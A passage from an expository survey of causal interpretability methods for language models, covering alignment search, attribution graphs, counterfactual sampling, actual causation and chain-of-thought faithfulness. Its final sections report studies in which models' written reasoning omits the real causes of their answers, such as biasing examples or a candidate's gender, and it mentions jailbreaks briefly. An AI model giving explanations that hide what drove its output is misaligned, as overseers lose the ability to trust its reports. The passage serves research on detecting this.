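Later work made the search practical for larger models. Zhang describes Boundless DAS, a 2023 version that learns how many directions each variable needs instead of trying different numbers. Its developers used it on Alpaca, a chatbot with 7 billion weights, and found directions corresponding to true-or-false variables in a simple numerical reasoning task. The alignments still worked when they varied the inputs and the surrounding text.

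Researchers can also use the same calculation to change the network. In interchange intervention training, they keep the location of each variable fixed and train the weights until patches have the effects that the causal model predicts. The Stanford AI Lab expects this to combine the benefits of ordinary learning from data with the structure of the causal model. The method only helps people who can train the network, so it can't explain a finished one.

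### When a diagram fits only some inputs

If 70% of interchange interventions give the predicted output, the diagram might be right for most inputs and wrong for a few, or it might misdescribe the network and succeed for some other reason. Pîslar and colleagues try to make such results more informative by using different diagrams for different inputs. For example, a network that adds a, b and c might compute a + b first when a is small, b + c first when a is medium, and the whole sum at once when a is large.

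The method first tests each candidate diagram on every pair of inputs. A program then finds the largest set of inputs on which one diagram reaches a required accuracy, assigns those inputs to that diagram, and repeats this with the remaining inputs. It assigns any input that no other diagram explains to the trivial diagram.

Assigning every input to the trivial diagram gives perfect accuracy but explains nothing. Using one detailed diagram for every input explains more but is often wrong. Because of this trade-off, Pîslar and colleagues report a combination's strength, the share of inputs it assigns to non-trivial diagrams, at each level of accuracy.

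Their second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. In layer 10 of a GPT-2 small model trained on this task, single diagrams from two of the groups they compared explained at most half of the inputs with perfect accuracy. Combining diagrams raised the share of inputs explained to 75% in one group and 88% in the other. When the researchers required only 80% accuracy, single diagrams already explained every input, so combining them did not help.

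The combinations describe the network better but may not explain it better. The program assigns an input to a diagram because the patches worked for that input, so it produces a list of inputs rather than a rule such as "when a is small". Someone would still have to find out what the listed inputs have in common to predict which diagram applies to an untested input. The lack of a rule matters little with 64 inputs but a great deal with ordinary text.

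### Attribution graphs

All of these tests start with a hypothesis about the variables. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a method that generates a diagram for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described it in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The researchers first train a transcoder, a network that imitates the feed-forward modules using features, most of which are inactive at any time. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the modules' output instead of reconstructing its own input. They then substitute the transcoder for the feed-forward modules to get a replacement model, whose parts are easier to name than the original neurons. Because the replacement model is imperfect, they add error terms for the prompt under study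 that make up the difference between the two models, and they fix the attention weights at their original values. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

The effect of one feature on the input to another is linear when the attention weights are fixed, so the researchers can calculate the strength of every arrow between features. They multiply the activation of the first feature by the total weight of the direct paths from it to the second. They then remove the weakest arrows and nodes, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

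The calculated arrows are exact for the local replacement model, but it is a hypothesis that they also describe the original network. The researchers test parts of this hypothesis by intervention. For example, Claude answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph has a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is an interchange intervention that tests a hypothesis taken from the graph. The researchers tested only selected groups of features this way, so most arrows in a published graph have not been tested by intervention.

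Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement about prompts they chose, so the share could differ for other kinds of prompts. They add that even their successful cases capture only a small part of what the model does. The graph also includes error terms, which stand for computation that the features don't explain, and it can't explain why an attention head attended to a particular word, because the researchers fixed the attention weights in advance.

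*Circuit-Diff* uses edited facts to locate knowledge in attribution graphs. Comparing the graphs of an original and an edited model is fair only if the transcoder describes both models equally well. *Circuit-Diff* reports that a transcoder trained on the original model becomes sharply worse as the number of edits grows, so it edits only one fact in each model. Anyone who retrains a model should therefore recheck its transcoder before trusting the new graphs.

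### Comparing the methods

Since nobody knows the true diagram of a language model, researchers have often judged each new method by their own examples. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced a common test in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding the components and connections that matter for a task. The other compares methods for finding where a network stores a given variable.

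The best methods for finding components were those that estimate the effects of patches from gradients and those that learn which connections they can remove. Distributed alignment search was best for finding variables, while the features of sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. The alignment search had an advantage because its training uses the same kind of intervention that the benchmark uses for scoring, whereas sparse autoencoders learn their features without information about which variable will be tested. Even so, a feature with a convincing name may not be the best place to intervene on the concept it is named after.

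### From one prompt to a general mechanism

Suppose a researcher changes some of a model's activations and the model starts refusing dangerous requests that it used to answer. Joshi and colleagues accept this as evidence that the change affects refusal under the conditions tested. They do not accept the claims that the researcher has found "the" refusal mechanism or that the change will work on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They cite work in which removing a set of components suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts but did so unreliably on others.

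They also say that claims about what a model would have done on a particular prompt are largely unverifiable without controlled data, which is too strict for claims about activations. If a model complied with a request, we can run it again on the same request, change the activations, and see whether it refuses. With random sampling turned off, all the background terms are the same, so we observe the counterfactual directly.

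Their caution is justified when the claim is about a concept. "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as dangerous" requires an alignment between "recognised as dangerous" and some set of activations. If the patch also changes how the model represents the request's topic or politeness, one of those changes may have caused the refusal. A researcher can test this by patching from dangerous requests that vary in topic and tone, and from polite but harmless requests. If recognising danger causes the refusal, all the patches from dangerous requests should produce refusals and the others should not.

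## Why did the model give this output and not another?

With random sampling turned off, running an edited prompt shows whether the edit would have changed a particular answer. But chatbots usually run with sampling on. A second run then differs from the first in both the edit and the random draw, so the random draw alone may have changed the answer.

As the drug example showed, an average effect may not hold in a single case. Even if we know exactly how much an edit changes the probability of "yes" for one CV, we still don't know whether the edit would have changed the answer this applicant received.

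### The chance that an edit would have changed the answer

Suppose a model outputs "yes" for a prompt with probability 0.7, and it output "yes" this time. For an edited version of the prompt, the probability of "yes" is 0.4. We want to know the chance that the edit would have turned this "yes" into a "no".

Suppose each random draw determines the answers to both prompts. Let a be the share of draws that give "yes" to the original prompt and "no" to the edited one. Together with a, the two known probabilities determine the shares of the other three answer pairs.

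| | "Yes" to edited prompt | "No" to edited prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to original prompt | 0.7 − a | a | 0.7 |
| "No" to original prompt | a − 0.3 | 0.6 − a | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so a lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Since the model's output was "yes", we divide by 0.7. The chance is therefore between 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43 and 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86. Running each prompt a million times would not narrow this range, because we never see what the same draw would have given for the other prompt.

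If the draws for the two prompts are independent, a is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the chance is 0.42 / 0.7 = 0.60. If the prompts share a draw, the result depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, both specify this step with a Gumbel-max SCM. The software adds a random number U_t to the log-probability of each token t and picks the token with the highest sum:

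token = argmax_t (log p_t + U_t)

We draw the random numbers U_t independently from the Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly its own probability, as in ordinary sampling. These numbers are the background terms in the SCM. To produce a counterfactual, we keep them and change the probabilities.

With only two possible answers, this rule is equivalent to drawing a number V uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The model outputs "yes" to the original prompt if V is below 0.7, and to the edited prompt if V is below 0.4. It output "yes" to the original prompt, so V was below 0.7. The edit would have changed the answer if V was between 0.4 and 0.7. Given that V was below 0.7, the probability of this is 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43.

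This is the lowest value consistent with the table, because under this rule the edit never turns a "no" into a "yes". Statisticians call this monotonicity. When there are only two possible outcomes, assuming monotonicity fixes the answer at 0.43, whatever else we believe about the sampler.

### From one token to a whole text

The figure of 0.43 reflects our ignorance of V. If the software had recorded that V was 0.55, we would know that the edit would have changed the answer. Chatzi and colleagues therefore store the state of the random number generator at every token. Reusing the original seed isn't enough, because a run that restarts partway through a text would apply the draws to the wrong positions.

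Ravfogel and colleagues deal with texts whose draws nobody recorded. They infer them as follows:

1. For each position in the text, draw a score for the token that won.
2. Draw scores for all the other tokens, on condition that they are lower than the winner's.
3. Subtract what the model itself contributed to each score, which leaves the random numbers.
4. Run the changed model with these random numbers.

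Many sets of random numbers fit the same text, so repeating the procedure gives a range of counterfactual texts.

Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B for a story, and it wrote about a Captain Lyra who finds treasure but loses her crew. They renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same random draws. The new story at first matched the old one word for word, but it ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. Since the draws were the same, the difference came from the name. The researchers also edited single tokens in two models' answers to 2,000 questions and regenerated the text that followed. That text stayed closer to the original when they reused the draws than when they made fresh ones.

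The method can also reveal effects that a comparison of groups would miss. Llama generated census records for 114 fictional people, in which women and men had the same median income. Chatzi and colleagues then changed each person's sex and kept the random draws the same. Incomes mostly stayed the same or fell for the people who were originally men, and mostly stayed the same or rose for those who were originally women.

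Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. They edited GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then generated counterfactuals for 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris. Of the counterfactuals, 54.6% mentioned Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris. Because the researchers had selected sentences that mentioned Paris, the random draws inferred from them tended to favour "Paris", and still did in the edited model. The edited model might produce "Rome" more often with fresh draws, so the result doesn't show that the edit fails almost half the time.

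Even the most precise edits changed the continuations of unrelated Wikipedia prompts by about 10% to 15%, measured by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. One different token can change everything that follows it, so a small change in the probabilities may have a large effect on a long text.

### Objections to fixing the draw

With more than two possible answers, samplers that give identical probabilities can give different counterfactuals. Suppose the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "maybe" are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the original prompt and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 for the edited one, and the original output was "yes". A common sampler lays the answers end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the one where V falls. If the order is "yes", "no", "maybe", the edit would not have changed the answer. If the order is "no", "yes", "maybe", the chance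 that the edit would have changed the answer to "maybe" is 40%. With Gumbel-max, that chance is about 17%.

Gumbel-max doesn't depend on an arbitrary order. It also has counterfactual stability, which means the answer can change only to one whose probability has grown by a larger factor. In the example, the probability of "maybe" doubled while that of "yes" stayed the same, so "yes" could become "maybe" but never "no". Software often samples from only the most likely tokens, and Chatzi and colleagues note that the guarantee can then fail.

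Neither argument shows that the sampler must be Gumbel-max. Both papers acknowledge that other stable samplers exist and may give different counterfactuals. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that Gumbel noise is the only choice, but their proof assumes that the sampler adds independent noise of the same kind to every token's log-probability.

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) rejects the idea that the draw should stay fixed. In a nondeterministic causal model, the probabilities are basic and no hidden number determines the outcome. The answer to one prompt is then no evidence of how the model would have answered another, so we use the probabilities for the edited prompt. In the example with two answers, this gives 0.60. Anyone with access to a chatbot can estimate this probability by running the edited prompt many times.

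Beckers grants that computers generate random numbers by fixed rules, but argues that taking those rules literally would make counterfactuals depend on irrelevant details. If the clock sets the seed, what the model would have said to another prompt could depend on the day of the week. He objects that the Gumbel approach substitutes a sampler that favours counterfactuals close to the actual output, and that it follows neither the actual sampler nor the idealised probabilities. Favouring such counterfactuals makes it needlessly hard to find a small edit that would have changed the answer, which is the goal of many explanations.

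Beckers also objects that Gumbel-max does more than ensure stability. In one example, three outputs have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the second occurs. A different input would give them probabilities 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Gumbel-max gives the third output a counterfactual probability of 0.65 instead of 0.6, and Beckers says that nothing in the observation justifies the increase. Within the Gumbel model, the increase arises because the second output occurred, so the random numbers for the other two were probably not very high, which makes those outputs' own probabilities matter more. But this is a reason for the increase only if we think the random numbers existed.

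His own proposal has the awkward consequence that an edit could be followed by a different output even if it had no effect on the model's probabilities. Suppose adding a space to the prompt leaves the probability of "yes" at 0.7. On his account, the model would have said "no" with probability 0.3 if the space had been added. To find out whether the edit mattered, we have to separate its effect from the effect of sampling the output again.

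Beckers allows for this by adding stability as an optional restriction. We rule out the outputs that stability forbids and rescale the probabilities of the rest. In the example of the space, the answer then stays "yes". But the restriction gives the wrong overall chance of "no" when the probability of "yes" falls from 0.7 to 0.4. After an actual "yes", the chance of a counterfactual "no" is still 0.6, and after an actual "no" it is 1. The overall chance of "no" is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72, but the model outputs "no" for the edited prompt only 60% of the time. Gumbel-max gives the correct value, 0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.60.

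An auditor can avoid most of this dispute by reporting the two probabilities, 0.7 and 0.4, along with the range from 0.43 to 0.86. An auditor who gives a single figure within the range also needs to state the assumption behind it.

### Keeping the meaning instead of the token

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, agree that something should carry over from the actual run, but they think it should be the meaning of the output. In their example, a model playing an adventure game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. We then ask what it would have done on meeting a lion, where option 2 is to face the animal. The Gumbel method raises the probability of the token "2" because the model picked it before, so the reckless option becomes more likely even though the model chose the cautious one with the bear.

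Pona and colleagues add a variable for the meaning of an action, such as whether it is cautious or bold. They infer from the observed meaning how likely each meaning would have been in the new situation, then adjust the action probabilities to match. Suppose the model facing the lion would normally choose its two cautious options with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and the bold one with probability 0.5. If the observed caution raises the probability of a cautious action from 0.5 to 0.8, the three probabilities become 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20. The method requires many samples from the model but nothing else.

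The researchers tested this on 250 biographies by GPT-2 XL, after changing the model's activations to make it write about women instead of men. With their method, the most likely profession changed in 4% of cases, compared with 40% for the token-level method. This comparison favours their method, which is designed to preserve the profession. The comparison also relies on a classifier to identify professions. In one example, the token-level text describes a woman with a law degree who edits a weekly column, and the classifier labels her an attorney instead of a journalist.

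More importantly, we may not want to preserve the profession. If GPT-2 XL gives women different jobs from men, the changes in the token-level texts could be evidence of bias, and a method that holds the profession steady would hide them. We have to choose what to preserve based on the question we are asking. The earlier difficulty also applies to meanings, because "cautious" and "bold" are two outcomes with known probabilities, just like "yes" and "no".

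### Reasons that back each other up

Even a deterministic model's output can be hard to explain. Suppose a model invites only applicants who have both a degree and five years' experience, and it rejects someone who has neither. Adding only a degree to her CV doesn't change the decision, and neither does adding only the experience. If a cause is something without which the result would have been different, neither the missing degree nor the missing experience caused the rejection. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The usual example is a forest fire started by two people who each dropped a match, when one match would have been enough.

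The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of an actual cause to handle such cases. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, a set of facts X caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- X and the outcome both occurred.
- With some other variables held at the values they actually had, changing X would have prevented the outcome. The set of variables held fixed can be empty.
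- No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

Changing only one of the rejected applicant's shortcomings would not reverse the decision, whatever else we hold fixed, but changing both would. The pair is therefore the cause, and each shortcoming is part of it. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version also let the investigator set other variables, within limits, to values they did not have. If we suppose that she had the experience, then having the degree would have changed the decision, and vice versa, so each shortcoming is a cause by itself in that version.

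Both versions are defensible, but "you were rejected because you have no degree" could lead this applicant to spend three years getting one and be rejected again. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure that would show her that a degree alone is not enough. A fact's degree of responsibility is 1 / (1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that fact makes a difference to the outcome. Each of her two shortcomings has a responsibility of 1/2, because the other would have to change first. If she had a third that was also enough for rejection, each would have 1/3.

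The cause also depends on which other output we have in mind. If the model puts an applicant on a waiting list, her missing degree may explain why it didn't invite her, and her good references why it didn't reject her.

### Removing a component that was in use

The same problem arises inside a network. Suppose attention layer 10 raises the score of the correct answer by 3. Layer 12 normally adds 1, but adds 3 if layer 10 is turned off. A late feed-forward module normally subtracts 1, which keeps the score from getting too high, but subtracts nothing if layer 10 is turned off.

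| Component | Normal run | Layer 10 removed | Layer 10 removed, the others frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer 10 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention layer 12 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| Late feed-forward module | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Score of the correct answer | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Removing layer 10 doesn't change the score, although that layer supplied most of it. The actual-cause definition correctly identifies layer 10 as a cause, because it lets us hold the other components at their actual values. Removing layer 10 then lowers the score from 3 to 0.

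The numbers are invented, but Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported both kinds of compensation in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how a language model recalls facts. When they removed an attention layer, a later one contributed more. They also found that late feed-forward modules normally lower the score of the most likely token. The compensation surprised them because it occurred in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to develop. Kevin Wang and colleagues had found similar compensation in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). When they disabled the attention heads that copied the right name into a sentence, other heads took over.

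Freezing the other components measures layer 10's direct effect on this output, while letting them react measures its total effect. Freezing also puts the network in a state it may never reach by itself, with layer 10 switched off but layer 12 producing the same output as when layer 10 was on.

Freezing also doesn't help when two components are each always enough to produce the answer, like the two matches. We then have to remove both together. The 144 attention heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 already form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so researchers can't test every combination in larger models.

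In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), Aaron Mueller argues that these failures predictably bias interpretability research, because most of its causal methods change one thing and check whether the output changes. These methods miss causes that are each sufficient by themselves. He adds that causal dependence in networks often isn't transitive, so A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. Suppose removing A lowers activation B from 5 to 3, and C responds only to whether B is above 2. Setting B to zero changes C, but removing A does not. A researcher who tests each arrow separately would draw A → B → C and could wrongly conclude that A influenced the output through this path.

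### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

Pearl defines two probabilities that separate the questions involved. The probability of necessity concerns cases where the cause and the outcome both occurred, and it is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficiency concerns cases where neither occurred, and it is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the outcome. Let p be the probability of the outcome with the cause and q the probability without it. If the cause never prevents the outcome, then

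probability of necessity = (p − q) / p

probability of sufficiency = (p − q) / (1 − q)

The 0.43 for the edited prompt was a probability of necessity. The matching probability of sufficiency is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which means that if the model received the edited prompt and said "no", there is a 50% chance that the original wording would have produced a "yes".

The two can differ greatly. Suppose we add one of two phrases to a set of requests and measure how often a model refuses.

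| | Phrase A | Phrase B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals with the phrase | 5% | 100% |
| Refusals without it | 0% | 90% |
| Average effect | 5 points | 10 points |
| Probability of necessity | 1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of sufficiency | 0.05 | 1 |

Phrase A has the smaller average effect, but it was necessary for every refusal that occurred with it. A user who got a refusal after writing phrase B would probably have got one without it. Necessity is more relevant than sufficiency for explaining a refusal that has already happened. A developer who wants to guarantee refusals needs a phrase that is sufficient to cause them.

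In the CV example, lacking a degree is sufficient for rejection, but it was not necessary for this applicant's rejection. Having a degree is necessary for an invitation but not sufficient. Asking only whether degrees affect the model's decision doesn't distinguish these facts.

Researchers can test whether a circuit is necessary by removing it, and whether it is sufficient by removing everything else. Joshi and colleagues warn that a circuit that passes the first test may still not be "the" mechanism. Researchers can just as easily dismiss a circuit that matters. If a network has two circuits that can each produce a dangerous answer, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. A developer who finds and disables only one may see no change in the model's answers and wrongly conclude that the circuit had nothing to do with them.

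## Do a model's own explanations name the causes of its output?

Most people who want to know why a chatbot gave an answer ask it. Asking takes little effort, and the reply may point to a cause that no auditor thought of testing, such as a line far back in the conversation. But the reply may also be a plausible invention. An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it, whereas reasoning written before the answer can, because the model computes each token from all the tokens already in the text.

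### Explanations written after the answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the explanations a model gives after its answer are not really explanations. When a user asks for one, the model predicts likely next tokens, as it does for any other request. It has no record of the weights, activations or training data that produced the answer, so it can't report them. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe. His example is the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and its answer was yes.

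Sarkar is right that asking for an explanation doesn't make the model inspect its own computation, but the model has more information than he suggests. If the request comes in the same conversation as the answer, attention gives the model access to activations at earlier positions, including those from which it computed the answer. Whether it uses them to explain itself is an empirical question. An explanation can also be correct without introspection, just as a colleague may know why you always miss the first meeting on Monday without having access to your thoughts.

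Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated both possibilities in *Would this change your answer?* Their program looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses to ordinary prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the program renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in only one of 30. The researchers then trained models on thousands of these experiments to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved substantially, even on types of prompts absent from the training data.

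To test whether this skill relied on private information, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign of introspection. Two small models are not enough to settle the matter, and the researchers note that another group did find an advantage for self-prediction in a narrower test.

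Training models to write free-form explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak models predict what the explained model would do after an edit, but misled strong models because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. A user can still treat such an explanation as a hypothesis and test it by editing the prompt.

### Reasoning as a mediator

A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) gives the probability that a model produces reasoning C and answer A from a question Q and instructions IS as

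p(C, A | IS, Q) = p(C | IS, Q) × p(A | C, IS, Q)

The last factor includes the question and instructions as well as the reasoning. The prompt can therefore affect the answer through the reasoning as a mediator, directly, or in both ways.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, used interventions to find out which of these happens. They kept the question the same and considered four causal diagrams for the instruction, the reasoning and the answer:

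- Chain: instruction → reasoning → answer.
- Common cause: reasoning ← instruction → answer. The reasoning only rationalises an answer that the model reaches without it.
- Both: a chain with an extra arrow from the instruction to the answer.
- Neither: no arrow into the answer from the instruction or the reasoning, so the question alone may determine it.

They tested the arrow from reasoning to answer by keeping the instruction fixed and corrupting the reasoning. For mathematical problems they changed digits in the reasoning, and for logical problems they negated the last third of its statements. They also replaced the reasoning with a correct solution where one was available. They tested the arrow from instruction to answer by keeping the reasoning fixed and either rephrasing the instruction or adding a hint such as "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong answer. They drew an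 arrow if accuracy changed significantly (p < 0.01). The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent.

| Task | No change | Corrupted reasoning | Correct reasoning | Wrong hint, original reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 78.2 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 22.8 |
| Multiplication | 45.4 | 0.0 | 63.8 | 41.2 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 74.2 | 1.8 | 100.0 | 74.6 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 52.0 | 42.7 | 77.7 | 50.3 |
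| FOLIO (logic) | 58.8 | 49.5 | not tested | 56.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 48.0 | 44.0 | not tested | 43.3 |

The word problems are the clearest case of a causal chain. GPT-3.5 followed the reasoning whether it was right or wrong, and the hint had no effect. On addition problems, the reasoning made almost no difference, but a wrong hint lowered accuracy by 55 points. Bao and colleagues also found that when GPT-3.5's reasoning on addition problems was incorrect, its answer was still correct more than 60% of the time, as we would expect if the answer didn't depend on the reasoning.

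They repeated this for three other models and drew these diagrams:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | common cause | common cause | both | common cause |
| Multiplication | both | chain | both | neither |
| GSM8K | chain | chain | both | both |
| ProofWriter | both | both | both | both |
| FOLIO | chain | neither | neither | common cause |
| LogiQA | both | neither | neither | common cause |

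Only four of the 24 combinations are chains, but the labels depend on sample size as well as on the models. A wrong hint lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.5 points on FOLIO, which has 204 questions, and by 1.7 points on ProofWriter, which has 600. Only the smaller drop was statistically significant, so only ProofWriter's diagram got an arrow from the instruction.

The experiment also can't rule out a direct arrow from the question to the answer, even when it finds a chain, because the question is still in the model's input when the model answers and none of the interventions changes the question.

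### How much of the reasoning does a model need?

A year earlier, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how much a model's reasoning influenced its answers, rather than only whether it did. They used an Anthropic model with 175 billion weights and eight multiple-choice tests. In one experiment, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The last two columns below give the approximate proportion of answers that changed, averaged over the positions of the cut or mistake.

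| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

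The model's reasoning affected its answers most on the tasks where it was least accurate without reasoning. Removing the reasoning changed more than 60% of its algebra answers but less than 10% of its science answers. On LogiQA, however, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning helped because its wording carried a hidden message or because the extra tokens gave the network more time to compute. Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, and replacing it with rows of dots gave no improvement. In this model, the benefit seems to have come from the content of the reasoning. Bao and colleagues mention later work in which models solved algorithmic tasks with such filler tokens, so the result may not hold for every model.

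On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion weights was more likely than one with 175 billion to change its answer after reasoning. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. A simpler description is that larger models less often need the reasoning to reach their answers. On separate addition problems, models of any given size relied more on reasoning as the problems got harder.

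If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is altered, it may still have used that reasoning. The question and the reasoning may each be enough to produce the answer, just as either of two matches may be enough to start a forest fire. The model may also correct an inserted mistake in the next sentence, which it can do only by processing the reasoning. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) prevents such corrections by corrupting a step and deleting everything after it, but the deletion is a second intervention.

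Developers can increase a model's reliance on its reasoning by changing how it reasons. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) had a model break a question into smaller ones. Corrupting this kind of reasoning changed the final answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought.

### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models write a long "thinking" passage, then a shorter set of steps, then the answer. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier experiment to five of these models. A chain appeared in 63% of the combinations of model and task, compared with 30% for five ordinary models. DeepSeek-R1 had a chain in five of the six tasks. The table gives DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in percent.

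| Task | No change | Random thinking | Corrupted steps | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-digit addition | 99.6 | 99.4 | 27.8 | 97.8 |
| Three-digit multiplication | 99.0 | 98.8 | 65.2 | 98.2 |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 96.2 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| ProofWriter | 89.3 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 88.7 |
| FOLIO | 79.9 | 78.4 | 63.7 | 79.4 |
| LogiQA | 80.7 | 80.6 | 74.0 | 81.2 |

These results are the best evidence against extending Sarkar's argument to reasoning that precedes the answer. When DeepSeek-R1 writes out the steps of an addition before giving the sum, those steps help produce the sum, and corrupting them lowered accuracy by 72 points. Sarkar says it makes no difference whether a user requests the answer and explanation together, which is reasonable if the answer comes first.

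The second column measures only the direct effect of the thinking passage, so it doesn't show that the passage is useless. Fu and colleagues replaced the passage but kept the steps that the model had written after the original thinking, so the result leaves out any effect the thinking had by producing good steps. Each experiment also left either the original thinking or the original steps for the model to use. Corrupting both could have a larger effect than the two separate experiments suggest.

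The labels also hide large differences in effect size. Addition is the one task where DeepSeek-R1 did not have a chain, because the hint lowered accuracy by a significant 1.8 points, while LogiQA counts as a chain although corrupting the steps lowered accuracy by only 6.7 points. The labels are not very stable either. Fu and colleagues retested the 24 combinations from the earlier study with fewer types of intervention, and seven got a different diagram. GPT-4 on word problems went from "chain" to "neither".

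Fu and colleagues credit the improvement to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. Of three Qwen models with 32 billion weights, the one trained mainly this way had chains in five tasks, while the ordinary model and the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs each had them in three. This fits their explanation, but a difference of two tasks is weak evidence.

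### A reason that never appears

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt to nudge the model towards a particular answer. The model's responses shifted towards that answer, but its reasoning gave other grounds and didn't mention the examples.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. The model chose Candidate B, a 26-year-old woman with good problem-solving skills, 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose Candidate B only 30% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills, personality and age, but never gender.

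Leaving out a cause is a different failure from giving reasoning that has no effect on the answer. GPT-3.5's reasoning may well have determined its verdict. One explanation praised the woman's problem-solving skills, and after the swap, another praised the age and experience of the candidate who was now the woman. If gender affected which qualities the reasoning praised, and the praise decided the verdict, the diagram is gender → reasoning → answer. Corrupting the reasoning would then change the answer, so the model would do well in the experiments of Lanham and colleagues even though its explanations left out the effect of gender.

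Conversely, a model that can add 7 and 5 without written steps may still write out a correct method that has no influence on its answer. The method omits nothing about the question, but deleting it does not change the answer.

Bao and colleagues expect models with a chain to give faithful reasons. Their experiment can't establish this because they keep the reasoning fixed when they add the hint, so they would miss a hint that works by changing the reasoning. To find out how gender affected the verdict on the nurses, we could give the model the swapped candidates with its original reasoning, correcting only the pronouns. If Candidate B still won, gender would be acting through the reasoning. If the other candidate won, gender would have a direct effect.

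### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

Matton and colleagues turn the nurse example into a general test. A language model lists the concepts in a question and writes edited versions in which one concept is changed or removed. They then calculate three quantities:

- A concept's effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities for the edited and the original question. This measure is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.
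- Its citation rate is how often the explanations for the original and edited questions imply that the concept influenced the answer.
- The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and citation rates across the concepts in a question.

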